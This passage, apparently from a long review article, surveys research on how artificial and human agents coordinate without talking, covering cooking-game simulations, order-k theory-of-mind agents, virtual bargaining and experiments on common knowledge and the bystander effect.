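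Pöppel and colleagues tested pairs of these agents in five kitchens based mostly on Carroll and colleagues' layouts. Two orders were always waiting, each for onion or tomato soup. The pairs played 20 games of 400 timesteps in each kitchen for every combination of susceptibilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

When both cooks knew the orders, reading intentions hardly helped. In a kitchen where each cook had everything it needed on its own side, the best of 121 combinations raised the score from 268.5 to 270.5. Each score has a standard error of nearly 4, and the best of so many combinations is likely to score slightly higher by chance. The cooks worked together reasonably well without reading intentions because the kitchen limited what they could do. For example, a cook who could do nothing else with an onion would put it where the other could reach it.

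When only one cook knew the orders, scores fell if the uninformed cook ignored its partner's intentions, but mostly recovered in four of the five kitchens if it followed them. The informed cook did best with a susceptibility of 0 or 0.1, while the best value for the uninformed cook ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, depending on the kitchen. When both had high susceptibility, each kept adopting the other's intentions and neither took the lead. Scores then fell sharply, and some pairs completed no orders.

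Pöppel and colleagues chose this simpler method partly because Bayesian Delegation is slow. When they ran the original program on their own computer, each timestep took 56 seconds and an average run took more than 35 minutes. Their agents needed 0.02 seconds per timestep. With the best susceptibilities, these agents completed 89% of runs, compared with 92% for Bayesian Delegation, but took 61 steps instead of 37.

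Reducing the amount of planning made Bayesian Delegation faster to compute but worse at cooking:

| Time per step | Steps to finish | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 56 seconds | 36.5 | 92% |
| 1.3 seconds | 51.0 | 86% |
| 0.27 seconds | 77.1 | 53% |

With the least planning, the agent was slower than Greedy had been in the original study. It uses the same cost estimates to choose its own moves and to interpret its partner's, so poor planning damages both. The results show that the quality of the inference depends on the quality of the planner, but not whether bad moves or bad inferences slowed the agent more.

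### When agents see only part of the kitchen

Bayesian Delegation depends on a history that every agent has seen. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026) adapts it for kitchens where new orders arrive during the run and each cook may see only its own side and the shared counter. A cook with this limited view must infer what is on the other side as well as what its partner is doing. For example, if an object disappears from the counter, the partner must have picked it up, and if a chopped tomato appears there, the partner must have had access to a tomato and a knife.

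In one version the cooks could also talk. A cook sent a message saying who it thought was doing what whenever its uncertainty about the allocation passed a threshold. With four possible allocations, it would send a message once the probability of the likeliest one fell below about 68%, if the rest was spread evenly over the other three. A language model estimated how probable the message would be under each allocation, and the listener used this as evidence alongside its partner's movements. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes a related design, in which a language model chooses the actions and receives a running estimate of its teammate's role.

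Groholski and colleagues tested queues of one, two and three orders in two layouts. In one layout each cook had all the tools and ingredients, and in the other the two cooks had different ones. When the cooks could see the whole kitchen, pairs that talked were about as fast as silent pairs using an adapted version of Bayesian Delegation. Each cook could already infer most of what a message would have contained from the other's movements.

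When the cooks could see only part of the kitchen, talking saved 18 steps on average, and the silent pairs took 58.5% longer. The advantage of talking generally grew with the number of orders and was largest with three orders and different equipment on each side. However, each combination of layout, visibility and queue length had only six runs, and sending messages carried no penalty and always succeeded.

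Both versions infer the allocation, so comparing them shows how much talking adds to inference, but not how much silent inference adds to planning. The only other agent was a plain language model, which failed to complete the orders in any setting. A planner that ignored its partner would have shown whether the silent pairs gained anything from the few traces they could see.

Pöppel and colleagues' uninformed cook did not know the orders, but it could watch everything its partner did and tell from this which soup to make. In Groholski and colleagues' partly visible kitchen, much of the partner's behaviour was hidden.

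## Simulations in which both agents model each other

In Wang and colleagues' simulations, each cook infers the whole division of labour as an outside observer would, so two copies of the same cook usually reach the same conclusion. An agent that instead predicts its partner's choice and adjusts to it can fail to coordinate, because the partner may be making the same adjustment.

Two agents that model each other can finish later than two that ignore each other. Suppose subtask X is at square 0 and subtask Y at square 7, as before, but both agents now start at square 3 and keep to their first choice until they reach it. Two order-0 agents ignore each other and walk to X, which is one step nearer. They arrive at step 3, then cross the whole corridor and finish at step 10. Two order-1 agents each expect the other to take X, so both walk to Y first and finish at step 11. An order-0 agent and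 an order-1 agent take one subtask each and finish at step 4, the best possible time.

Deeper reasoning does not solve this. An order-2 agent expects its partner to avoid X, so it goes to X, as an order-0 agent would. An order-3 agent goes to Y. Two agents of the same order always pick the same end. The pair succeeds only if one order is odd and the other even.

### Orders that fit together

In Mu and colleagues' formal version of the orders, an order-0 agent picks the action a with the highest value Q(s, a) in state s. An agent of any higher order k picks the action a with the highest value Q(s, b, a), where b is the action that a partner of order k − 1 would take at the same moment.

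Mu and colleagues call two orders *aligned* if they differ by one. In their experiments, the language model Llama 3.3 replaced the calculations. It read a description of the situation, predicted the partner's action if its order required this, and then chose its own action. Each pairing played each task 30 times.

In the simplest task, two agents chose between A and B for 15 rounds and each earned 5 points whenever their choices differed, so the maximum was 75. In one version, each agent saw only its partner's last choice. Suppose both have just chosen A. An order-0 agent expects its partner to choose A again, so it switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Aligned pairs therefore differ from the next round onwards. Two order-1 agents keep choosing A, while misaligned pairs without an order-1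 agent keep switching together.

| Task | Aligned pairs | Misaligned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, last choice visible (points) | 75 | 0 |
| A or B, running totals visible (points) | 75 | 0 to 22 |
| First navigation task (steps, limit 30) | 6 | 23 to 30 |
| Second navigation task (steps, limit 30) | 7 to 8 | 30 |
| Symmetric kitchen (steps, limit 100) | 44 to 51 | 84 to 100 |

When the agents saw running totals of their partner's choices, some misaligned pairs escaped the cycle. Switching back and forth made the totals for A and B nearly equal, and small random variations in the language model's answers could then lead the two agents to choose differently.

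In the navigation tasks, two agents had to reach separate targets on a grid without entering the same square or swapping places. The second grid was so narrow that one agent had to back away from its own target to let the other pass. Misaligned pairs almost never managed this. But neither agent could do the other's job, so these tasks test who gives way rather than who takes which subtask.

The kitchen comes closer to letting any agent take any task, since either cook could do any part of making the soup. Mu and colleagues adapted the cramped floor plan from the 2019 cooking game so that its two halves mirrored each other. Two order-0 cooks failed in all 30 runs, and duplicated trips alone are unlikely to explain so many failures. In one run that Mu and colleagues describe, both cooks approached the pot at step 5. An order-0 cook tried to enter the same square as its partner, whereas an order-1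 cook in the same position expected the partner to move there and waited. Two order-0 cooks probably keep blocking each other in this way. Much of the benefit of alignment in this kitchen may therefore come from avoiding these blockages, and less from dividing up the cooking.

These agents also work out the partner's next action from the current state instead of reading its intentions as Lim and colleagues' cooks do. A fixed-order agent never revises its assumption about how its partner thinks, even after 15 failures in a row.

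### Estimating the partner's order

Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent does revise this assumption. It simulates three partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and treats each as an expert that predicts the real partner's next action. It acts on one expert's prediction, observes what the partner does, and lowers its rating of every expert that was wrong. The agent therefore only has to identify which of three kinds of reasoner its partner is, which is easier than predicting the partner's actions directly.

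Mu and colleagues tried two standard rules for choosing an expert. *Follow-the-Leader* uses the expert with the fewest mistakes so far. *Hedge* picks at random but favours experts with better records, because each mistake multiplies an expert's weight by about 0.37. After one round in which only the order-1 expert was right, the agent follows that expert with probability 0.58 and each of the other two with probability 0.21. After three such rounds, it follows the order-1 expert with probability 0.91.

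Both rules worked well with partners of a fixed order. In the game with only the last choice visible, Follow-the-Leader scored 75 with partners of orders 0 and 2 and 70 with partners of order 1. The 5-point difference is one lost round, as expected if the agent begins by assuming an order-0 partner. Hedge scored between 70 and 73 because it occasionally tried the wrong expert.

Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0 together. If ties between experts go to the lowest order, both agents begin by assuming an order-0 partner who will switch, so both stay. Only the order-1 expert predicted that the other agent would stay, so both agents now follow that expert, expect the other to stay again, and switch. The order-1 expert is then wrong and the other two are right, which leaves all three with one mistake. Both agents return to the order-0 expert, and the cycle repeats. Each agent learns correctly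 from its partner's last move, but the partner's behaviour has changed by the time the agent acts on what it learned.

Two Hedge agents averaged 68 points, losing fewer than one and a half rounds. Each draws its expert separately, so they soon make different choices by chance. All three experts then predict that the partner will repeat its choice, and the pair stays coordinated. Because the random draw breaks the tie, choosing at random without any model of the partner would do about as well.

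In the kitchen, however, two adaptive agents took about 51 steps under either rule. The language model's choices were less consistent there, which may have broken the ties anyway. In Mu and colleagues' comparison with a wider range of partners, the adaptive agents took 48 to 49 steps, while order-1 agents averaged 56. An agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 49 without explicit theory of mind.

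### When several choices fit

Alignment mattered less in a version of the choosing game with three options. The agents again scored when their choices differed, so whatever one picked, two of the other's three options would work. Misaligned pairs scored between 35 and 66 points, and aligned pairs between 47 and 74. Agents choosing at random would average 50, so some aligned pairs did no better than chance.

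Mu and colleagues also made the language model's answers much more random in this experiment, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the third option. Both changes should help misaligned pairs because they make the two agents less likely to keep choosing the same thing. In a kitchen with five open subtasks, many combinations usually work, and cooks who misjudge each other's reasoning will often choose different subtasks anyway. They are most likely to choose the same one when only one or two subtasks are worth doing.

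### Why two modelling cooks did best elsewhere

Two order-1 agents were among the worst pairs in Mu and colleagues' experiments, yet Lim and colleagues' best simulated pairs were two order-1 cooks. The yielding rule explains most of the difference. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, an order-1 agent adjusts to whatever it predicts, and its partner may do the same. Under the yielding rule, only the farther cook gives way. In the original corridor, that would be B.

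Comparing distances works like a convention that both cooks happen to share. It fails when the distances are equal, as in the symmetric corridor, where neither cook would yield and both could go to X. Even then, the randomness in Lim and colleagues' planner would help. If X and Y have the same internal reward and Y is one step farther, each cook picks Y 38% of the time, so they initially choose different ends in 47% of cases.

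Mu and colleagues deliberately made such ties common. They mirrored the kitchen to make coordination harder, and they started every run of the choosing game just after a failure. If the opening moves had been random, about half the pairs would have succeeded in the first round, and agents that coordinate once tend to keep doing so. The misaligned pairs that scored 0 would then have averaged about 37 points. These choices suit a study of how agents break ties, but they make the results a poor guide to how often two modelling agents would get in each other's way in an ordinary kitchen.

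### When the agents have different roles

Higher orders of theory of mind can be more useful when the two agents have different roles and one knows something that the other doesn't. *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij) simulates a game in which agents can pass on information only by moving. A sender and a receiver each have a token in the centre of a nine-tile grid, and only the sender knows where both tokens should end up. The sender moves first and must finish on its own target tile, but it can choose a route that hints at the receiver's target. The receiver then moves. If they fail, the receiver isn't told where it should have gone.

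Two order-0 agents learn this game very badly. Suppose the sender goes right, up, left and left to indicate tile 3, and the receiver goes to tile 6. The sender concludes that this route makes the receiver go to tile 6, while the receiver concludes that it means any tile except 6. An order-1 receiver avoids the misunderstanding by putting itself in the sender's position and realising that the sender now expects this route to send the receiver to tile 6, and will use it for that tile in future.

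De Weerd and colleagues counted the failed attempts before a pair had succeeded with all 56 combinations of targets. Senders preferred any short route in one setting and a short route through the receiver's target in another.

| Sender's order | Receiver's order | Failures, any short route | Failures, route through the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 771 | 776 |
| 1 | 0 | 221 | 225 |
| 2 | 0 | 258 | 249 |
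| 0 | 1 | 49 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 139 | 85 |
| 2 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 290 | 109 |
| 1 | 2 | 108 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 144 | 0 |

With arbitrary short routes, an order-0 sender and an order-1 receiver did best, and raising either agent's order led to more failures. When the receiver interprets the sender's moves, the sender does better by behaving predictably than by anticipating the interpretation.

Order 2 helped only when the receiver could draw inferences from the senders' preference. An order-1 receiver that sees the route right, up, left, left can work out that its target is tile 3 or tile 6, because a sender would have taken a different route for any other target. An order-2 sender foresees this ambiguity and goes up, right, left, left instead, which leaves only tile 3. Such a sender never failed when paired with a receiver of order 1 or 2, even with routes the pair had never used before.

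Two order-2 agents are misaligned by Mu and colleagues' definition, but they also succeeded every time. De Weerd and colleagues' agents can reason at any order up to their maximum, and they lose confidence in an order when its predictions are poor. They also have different roles, so two agents reasoning in the same way don't make the same move. However, the game gives one agent private knowledge, so it is more like a kitchen where only one cook has seen the customer's order than one where both cooks see everything.

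### What the agents would agree to do

Instead of nesting predictions, each agent can work out what the two would agree on if they could negotiate openly, and then do its own part of that agreement. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, propose that people often coordinate this way. On their account, this lets people avoid the regress that arises when each person's choice depends on a prediction of the other's, and neither has a starting point because the other hasn't decided yet either.

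Their simplest example is a game called Hi–Lo, in which two players earn 2 points each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. If each expects the other to choose Low, Low is the best reply, so best replies alone can't rule out both choosing Low. But players who could talk would immediately agree on High.

Misyak and Chater call an agreement feasible if neither player can gain by breaking it at the other's expense. They rank feasible agreements by the product of the two players' gains over having no agreement. Virtual bargaining makes its most distinctive predictions where interests conflict. With a shared reward, neither player can gain at the other's expense, so every joint plan is feasible and the best agreement is the plan that earns the team most. Virtual bargaining then selects the same plan as a joint planner and has the same difficulty with ties. Two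 agents on the same square of the symmetric corridor would agree that one should go left and the other right, but not on which agent should go left.

Misyak and Chater don't address such ties, except to suggest that a shared habit of mind may settle some of them. If two people must name the same make of car and both think of Ford first, Ford is the natural agreement. *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2024) deals with the remaining cases by having each player watch which agreement the partner seems to be following. To test this, the researchers had pairs of people play 30 rounds of a game without communicating. In each round, both players decided whether to press a button. They shared a large bonus only if exactly one pressed, though that player also took some points from the other. One player was red and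 the other blue, and a coloured die was rolled before each round.

The players could agree to each press when the die shows their own colour, or equally well when it shows the other's. They could also ignore the die and take turns. Le Pargneux and colleagues' model counts how often the partner has pressed on red, blue, yellow, odd and even rounds, and becomes less likely to press on the kinds of round where the partner usually does. It represents the rule the partner follows, but not the partner's beliefs.

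In the first experiment, with 118 people in the analysis, the agreement model reproduced 67.0% of individual choices. A model that repeated rewarded actions reproduced 61.5%, and random guessing would get 50%. The advantage is modest and depends on how heavily the comparison penalises extra parameters. By one standard measure, the agreement model best described 36 people and the reward model 30. By a stricter measure, the agreement model best described 24 and the reward model 30. Some players seem to have looked for a tacit agreement, while others may just have repeated actions that had been rewarded.

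Building a working agent that uses virtual bargaining is harder than using the theory to describe people's choices. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot*, acknowledges that building such a robot would raise difficult conceptual and computational problems and require a deeper theory of bargaining.

### An imagined "We"

*Exploring an Imagined "We" in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) presents a working model of a shared viewpoint in a hunting game. Each hunter imagines that a single mind, "We", controls the whole team. The hunter draws a target at random according to its current beliefs about which prey "We" is chasing, works out how the team should hunt that prey, and carries out its own part. It then treats everyone's movements, including its own, as evidence of the target "We" has chosen.

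Suppose there are two prey, one on the left and one on the right, and each of three hunters steps towards the team's target with probability 0.9 and towards the other prey with probability 0.1. If two hunters step left and one steps right, the odds that the left prey is the team's target are (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) to (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 9 to 1. All three hunters saw the same steps, so the one who went right also infers this and will probably join the others.

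In the game, three hunters chased one, two or four prey that moved faster than they did, and the whole team earned a point whenever a hunter touched one. Tang and colleagues compared 11 teams of three people with teams of "Imagined We" hunters and teams trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a shared reward. With one prey, both kinds of artificial team used the same trained hunting policy. With more prey, the "Imagined We" hunters kept this policy and inferred the target, while the reward-sharing hunters were trained separately for each number of prey.

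As the number of prey grew, the reward-sharing teams scored less and less, while the "Imagined We" teams' scores did not change significantly. The human teams scored most with four prey. They also stayed in contact with a prey longest, which suggests that they had cornered it. The "Imagined We" hunters had the next longest contact.

This supports the claim that a shared reward alone doesn't keep a team on one target. It is weaker evidence that the hunters needed to infer an intention, because the reward-sharing hunters had to learn to choose a target and to catch it at the same time. A better comparison would give the one-prey policy to hunters that choose their target by a fixed rule, such as always chasing the prey nearest to the middle of the team. If they did equally well, a convention would be enough to coordinate the team.

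Tang and colleagues also replaced one person in recordings of the human teams with an artificial hunter. The team's touches were distributed across the prey more like in the original game when the replacement was an "Imagined We" hunter than when it was a reward-sharing hunter. However, the recorded people could not react to their new teammate. A later study, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an "Imagined We"* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2025), put the artificial hunters in live games with people and found that "Imagined We" hunters could cooperate with them. According to the project's web page, teams of people and "Imagined We" hunters matched all-human teams in performance and in how the teamwork felt to the players, while adding reward-sharing hunters made both worse.

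One demonstration on that page shows a mixed team briefly making the same mistake as two order-1 agents. The artificial hunter chased the same prey as one person, then switched to another prey just as the second person joined the chase. All three later settled on the same prey.

Hunters need to choose the same target, whereas cooks usually need to choose different subtasks. In Tang and colleagues' model, all three hunters always chase the same prey. Tang and colleagues suggest that people did better than the model with four prey because people were more flexible, for instance by letting a third hunter leave when two already had a prey under control. They say the next step is to combine flexible assignments with a shared intention.

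In principle, "We" could choose between divisions of labour instead of between prey. In the symmetric corridor, each agent would draw one of the two equally good divisions at random. If they drew different ones, both would step the same way. Those steps would support both divisions equally, so the agents would draw again. They would waste one step on average before separating. Wang and colleagues' agents don't draw a division at random, so in an exact tie they depend on small differences between their cost estimates.

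## Experiments with people

In Rubinstein's mail game, two players who reason through every step fail to coordinate, no matter how many messages they exchange. Researchers can test whether people reason this way by controlling what each player knows about the other's knowledge.

### The butcher and the baker

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, asked people to imagine working in a market. A baker can make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit. Hot dog buns earn more, but only if the butcher makes hot dogs. This is worthwhile for the butcher only when the price is high. On those days, both do best if they work together, and each loses out by trying it alone.

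A messenger or a loudspeaker told the players about the price. The researchers ran four experiments with 1,033 people in total, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Thomas gave these approximate rates in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015):

| What the baker knows | Share who tried to work together |
|---|---|
| The price is high (private knowledge) | 15% |
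| The butcher knows the price too (shared knowledge) | 50% |
| The butcher also knows that the baker knows (shared knowledge) | 50% |
| Everyone heard it from the loudspeaker (common knowledge) | 85% |

*Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that in one version of the game the rates were about 10% for private knowledge, just under half for both kinds of shared knowledge, and 90% for common knowledge.

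The step-by-step reasoning used in the mail game implies that a baker should make buns only in the last case. Half of the people with shared knowledge tried to work together anyway.

Bakers who made buns without a loudspeaker announcement were probably often disappointed. Suppose that rolls earn 6 points, and that buns earn 10 if the butcher makes hot dogs and nothing otherwise. A baker should then make buns only if the butcher is at least 60% likely to make hot dogs. If the baker knows that the butcher knows the price, but the butcher has heard nothing about the baker, the butcher has only private knowledge and would make hot dogs 15% of the time. Buns would then earn 1.5 points on average. If the butcher also knows that the baker knows, buns would earn about 5 points, still less than rolls. After a loudspeaker announcement, buns would earn 8.5 points.

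Unlike Rubinstein's players, people in this game did not give up entirely, and they paid little attention to the difference between the two levels of shared knowledge. Thomas and colleagues conclude that people treat common knowledge as "a distinct cognitive category" that lets them coordinate.

*The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023) extended the idea to groups that earn a reward only if their members contribute enough in total. People contributed more when the required amount was common knowledge, apparently because they were more certain that others would contribute. In a separate experiment, children could use common knowledge to coordinate by age six.

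### A job that only one person needs to do

Buns and hot dogs are worth making only if both people take part, but most kitchen subtasks need only one cook. Thomas, De Freitas and colleagues (2016) studied a job that any one person could do in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect*. In the bystander effect, each person becomes less likely to help as the number of potential helpers grows.

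*The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility* (Jarrett, 2016) describes three experiments with more than 2,000 online participants. Participants imagined renting market stalls in groups of two or five and earning $1 a day, which was real money. Sometimes the market's manager needed one merchant to fetch supplies. A merchant who volunteered lost half a day's earnings, but if nobody did, every merchant lost the full dollar.

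The researchers again varied who knew what. Pinker, one of the researchers, describes the results in an excerpt from his 2025 book published by Behavioral Scientist:

| What a merchant knows | What the merchant can expect of the others | What people tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Help is needed | They have not heard, so they won't help | Volunteer |
| The others know that too | Each thinks nobody else knows, so they will help | Hold back |
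| The others know that the merchant knows | They expect the merchant to help, so they won't | Volunteer |
| The others know that the merchant knows that they know | They expect the merchant to hold back, so they will help | Hold back |
| Everyone heard it from a loudspeaker | They could do either | In between |

People followed this zigzag "more or less", in Pinker's words. Two merchants whose knowledge differs by one level tend to do opposite things, so one of them does the job. This is similar to the pattern with Mu and colleagues' orders of theory of mind.

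When only one person should act, common knowledge can leave it unclear who that is. This is almost the reverse of the butcher and baker's situation, where common knowledge made it easiest to work together. Suppose Bob notices that the soup is ready, and Ann, standing behind him, sees him notice. Bob thinks nobody else has seen it, so he serves it, and Ann can safely start the next order. If they had noticed it in full view of each other, they would need another way to decide who serves, such as which of them is closer.

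Common knowledge can work out badly under these payoffs. A merchant who volunteers keeps 50 cents for certain, while one who holds back keeps $1 if somebody else volunteers and nothing otherwise. The two choices are equally good when there is a 50% chance that somebody else will volunteer. If all merchants are equally likely to volunteer, this happens when each volunteers with a probability of 50% in a group of two and 16% in a group of five. Nobody would then volunteer 25% of the time in a group of two and 42% of the time in a group of five. In the experiments, people with common knowledge did volunteer less in groups of five. With private knowledge or the levels in between, group size made little or no difference.

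But merchants have a reason not to volunteer that cooks with a shared reward don't have. Two merchants who pooled their earnings would have $1.50 if one volunteered, $1 if both did, and nothing if neither did. Each should then volunteer unless the other is more than 75% likely to. With five merchants, the threshold is a 90% chance that at least one other will. A cook with a shared reward should therefore be much less willing to leave a job to somebody else than a merchant who keeps their own earnings.

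The experiments show that people can use several layers of knowledge to decide whether to take on a job. But the researchers described each layer to the merchants in words, and the merchants had no movements to watch. A cook would have to work out what a teammate has noticed and cook at the same time. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* cites a 2016 study by Gershman and colleagues, who found that people under time pressure or mental load are more likely to assume that others act out of habit.

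### What people infer from a public event

A loudspeaker could make people coordinate even if they don't think about each other's knowledge. De Freitas and colleagues point out that corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without any theory of mind, and that the earlier experiments do not prove that people coordinated by reasoning about knowledge. They therefore asked people directly what the characters in short scenes knew about each other.

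In the first experiment, 60 people read about events such as two neighbours seeing a car crash. When the neighbours saw the crash together, participants were 88% confident on average that one neighbour was aware of it. Their confidence was only somewhat lower for more deeply nested beliefs, at 76% for two levels and 73% for six.

In the second experiment, 57 people watched animations of two security guards who saw a student spill coffee in a library. One question was whether a guard had reason to hold a belief with 18 levels, too many for anyone to follow. When the guards had seen each other watching, 89.5% of participants agreed that the belief was justified, compared with 17.5% when neither guard could see the other. This supports the idea that people infer the deeper levels from seeing an event as public.

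People also inferred too much. When neither guard could see the other, participants still gave 30% to 36% confidence to beliefs about what the other guard knew, although these beliefs had no basis. Two of the researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study, until the third noticed it. Cooks on opposite sides of a wall could likewise assume too easily that the other knows what they have seen or done. But the participants were judging other people's beliefs, so the experiments don't show how often such mistakes would disrupt a shared task.

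### Pairs in a busy kitchen

*Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* reports how people divided the work in *Cooperative Cuisine*, a cooking game in which players move freely instead of one square at a time. Researchers at Bielefeld had 15 pairs play in four kitchens for five minutes each. The players sat in separate rooms, and orders disappeared if nobody served them in time.

The pairs could talk freely over headsets, and they discussed strategy at greater length between rounds, so they could agree on conventions before the next kitchen. The researchers describe "remarkably little explicit communication" during play, but they published before finishing their analysis of the recordings and give no count of words or messages.

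To measure how often responsibilities changed, the researchers recorded who used each piece of equipment or did each task. The *fluidity* of a cutting board, for example, is the proportion of times that the next use is by a different player. If players use the board 50 times and it changes hands 10 times, its fluidity is about 0.2.

A pair can also divide kitchen work in more than one way. One player might make the tomato soups and the other the onion soups, or one might chop while the other cooks. The researchers averaged fluidity under each of these two divisions and used the lower average as the *pattern dynamics* score. A score near zero means the pair kept to one division throughout.

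In the first kitchen, the five pairs that earned the most points had pattern dynamics scores between 0.18 and 0.31, in the upper half of the range. Even under the division of tasks or equipment that fitted each pair best, these changed hands at roughly a fifth to a third of successive uses. But frequent role changes did not guarantee success, since some pairs with low dynamics scores earned about as many points as pairs with scores of 0.28 and 0.29.

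Across all four kitchens, the average score for how evenly players shared the work within each task was above two thirds, where 1 means an equal split. The layout explains some of this sharing. In the fourth kitchen, a counter separated the players, so they had to share the work on every meal but could hardly exchange roles.

Some role changes began with speech. One pair started by making different soups, realised after about a minute that they were too slow, and agreed that one would fetch ingredients while the other chopped. In another pair, the player who usually cooked and served the meals failed to serve one in time. The players adjusted their roles after a brief discussion, then made further changes without discussion. At one point, one player moved to the other's area to fetch onions, and the other responded by using the cutting board.

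In the clearest example of silent coordination, which lasted two seconds, both players were heading for the same narrow gap, and one moved aside without stopping while the other went through. The player who moved aside may have predicted where the other was going and what they needed to do next, or may have followed a habit of making way. The researchers accept that either explanation, or a mixture of the two, could be right.

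In the third kitchen, a circular corridor where players could not pass each other, one pair agreed aloud to always walk anticlockwise. Another pair never discussed a strategy, but one player gradually settled on the left side and the other on the right. The first pair scored 120 and the second 140. Two pairs are too few to show which method is better, but the second pair shows that people can arrive at a workable division without discussing it.

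Players sometimes also noticed a partner's mistake from the partner's actions. When one player began assembling a burger with a raw patty, the other recognised the goal, realised the player didn't know the patty needed cooking, and told them it did. A silent partner could have made the same inference, but would have had to correct the mistake by taking the patty or cooking another.

In questionnaires afterwards, players generally said that they could predict their partners and that their partners could predict them. The researchers don't treat these answers as a useful measure of what the players were thinking during the game. The study also had no comparison group whose members could not read each other's intentions, so it can't show how much this ability contributed to the scores. Some of the differences between pairs came from how well they handled the controllers and how well they knew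 each other.

### An artificial partner that models the person

Researchers can vary whether an artificial teammate has a theory of mind, which they can't do with a human one. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 68 people play a burger-making game with an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. Everyone played with two versions of the agent. One used the person's past actions and messages to form a belief about them and adjusted its behaviour to fit, while the other couldn't do this. The researchers also split the participants into four groups that differed in how people and agents could communicate, from two-way messaging to no messages.

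The agent's theory of mind had no significant effect on the team's score, but it made people feel that they understood the agent better and that the agent understood them. Participants based these impressions more on what the agent did than on what it wrote, and tended to believe that it understood them when its actions fitted with theirs. An agent that followed a convenient convention could give the same impression without inferring anything about the person.

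A null result does not mean that the effect was zero. By a rough calculation, an experiment in which 68 people each play with both versions has an 80% chance of detecting an average change about a third as large as the standard deviation of the individual changes. The silent condition, the most relevant one here, had only about 17 people if the groups were equal in size. In that group alone, the average change would have to be about twice as large for the same chance of detection.

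Two-way communication lowered the score. Most participants thought messages added to their workload, and many ignored them while playing. Groholski and colleagues' artificial cooks, by contrast, could send messages without penalty. In a fast game, the time a person spends reading and writing messages can outweigh the benefit.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that actions can communicate as effectively as words because the person and the agent model each other. The scores are consistent with people learning enough by watching the agent, but they are weaker evidence that the agent also needs to model the person. If it did, teams should have done noticeably worse when the agent lacked that ability.

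### A partner whose choices people could not see

Seow and colleagues tested an agent's predictions more directly by hiding its choices from the person. A medic and a firefighter rescue people from a burning building, and in each round they each choose one of two rooms at the same time. They share the reward, and the firefighter can also help the medic by suppressing the fire if they choose the same room.

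For example, suppose two equally distant rooms have equally strong fires. With suitable values in Seow and colleagues' formulas, the firefighter can rescue 30 people and the medic 35 if they go to different rooms, for a total of 65. If they go to the same room, the medic can rescue 55 because the firefighter suppresses the fire, so together they can rescue up to 85. They should therefore go together if each room holds 100 people but separate if each holds 50, since together they could then rescue at most 50.

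Every participant played 90 rounds. In a third of them the best choice was to go together, in another third to separate, and in the remaining third one room was better whatever the partner did. The researchers recruited 240 people online and kept 194 after checking their attention and answers. They assigned each person one of four artificial partners, whose results they put on a scale from 0 for the worst possible reward in a round to 1 for the best:

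| Artificial partner | Average team score |
|---|---|
| Chose at random | 0.54 |
| Learned from its own choices and ignored the person | 0.65 |
| Also predicted the person's choice | 0.64 |
| Made the optimal choice | 0.86 |

Predicting the person's choice made no significant difference. After allowing for the type of round and the amount of practice, the researchers estimated a loss of 0.009 points, with a standard error of 0.008. This seems to rule out all but a very small benefit. However, their regression appears to treat all 17,460 choices as independent, although they came from only 194 people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

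The agent did not predict people's choices very accurately. It used a model of how people learn from experience, with the same standard settings for everyone, and even by the end of the experiment the model matched at most 65% of their choices. In a round where the partners should separate, an agent with 65% accuracy that avoids the room it expects its partner to choose would succeed 65% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent that chooses at random.

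When Seow and colleagues fitted the settings to each person, the model's accuracy reached 80% within five blocks of three rounds. They then replayed the participants' recorded choices with agents that used the fitted models. Agents that predicted the person's choice now did better in the rounds where the partners should separate, and their advantage grew with practice. But the researchers had fitted the settings to the same choices that the agents had to predict, which made prediction easier than it would be with a new partner. The participants also could not react to the new agents, because their choices were recorded beforehand.

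The researchers based participants' bonuses only on the rounds in which one room was always better, so people earned nothing extra for doing well in the rounds that tested coordination. This may have made their choices in those rounds less consistent and harder to predict.

The null result shows that predictions are not enough to improve coordination if they are often wrong. It is weaker evidence about agents that can watch a partner move and change their own plans in response.

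### Silence and mutual adjustment

Lim and colleagues' trial, in which people gained 121.8 points by playing with a cook that had an intention model, is the largest of these experiments to combine silence with a partner whom people could watch:

| Experiment | Communication between partners | Could people watch their partner act? |
|---|---|---|
| Butcher and baker | None | No |
| Merchants who may need to help | None | No |
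| Cooperative Cuisine | Free speech | Yes |
| Burger kitchen, silent group | None | Yes |
| Burger kitchen, other groups | Messages in one or both directions | Yes |
| Rescue task | None | No |
| Lim and colleagues' kitchens | None, including gestures | Yes |

People who can watch an artificial partner can also adapt to it. In Wang and colleagues' study, observers could often tell which subtask a simulated cook was doing. A player may use the same ability to coordinate with an agent that has no intention model, so a high team score doesn't show that the agent inferred the person's intentions.

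If researchers assign two versions of an agent at random, any reliable difference in score is due to the differences between the versions. Part of that effect may still come from how people respond to the agent. For example, someone who notices that an agent always gives way may stop hesitating and work faster.

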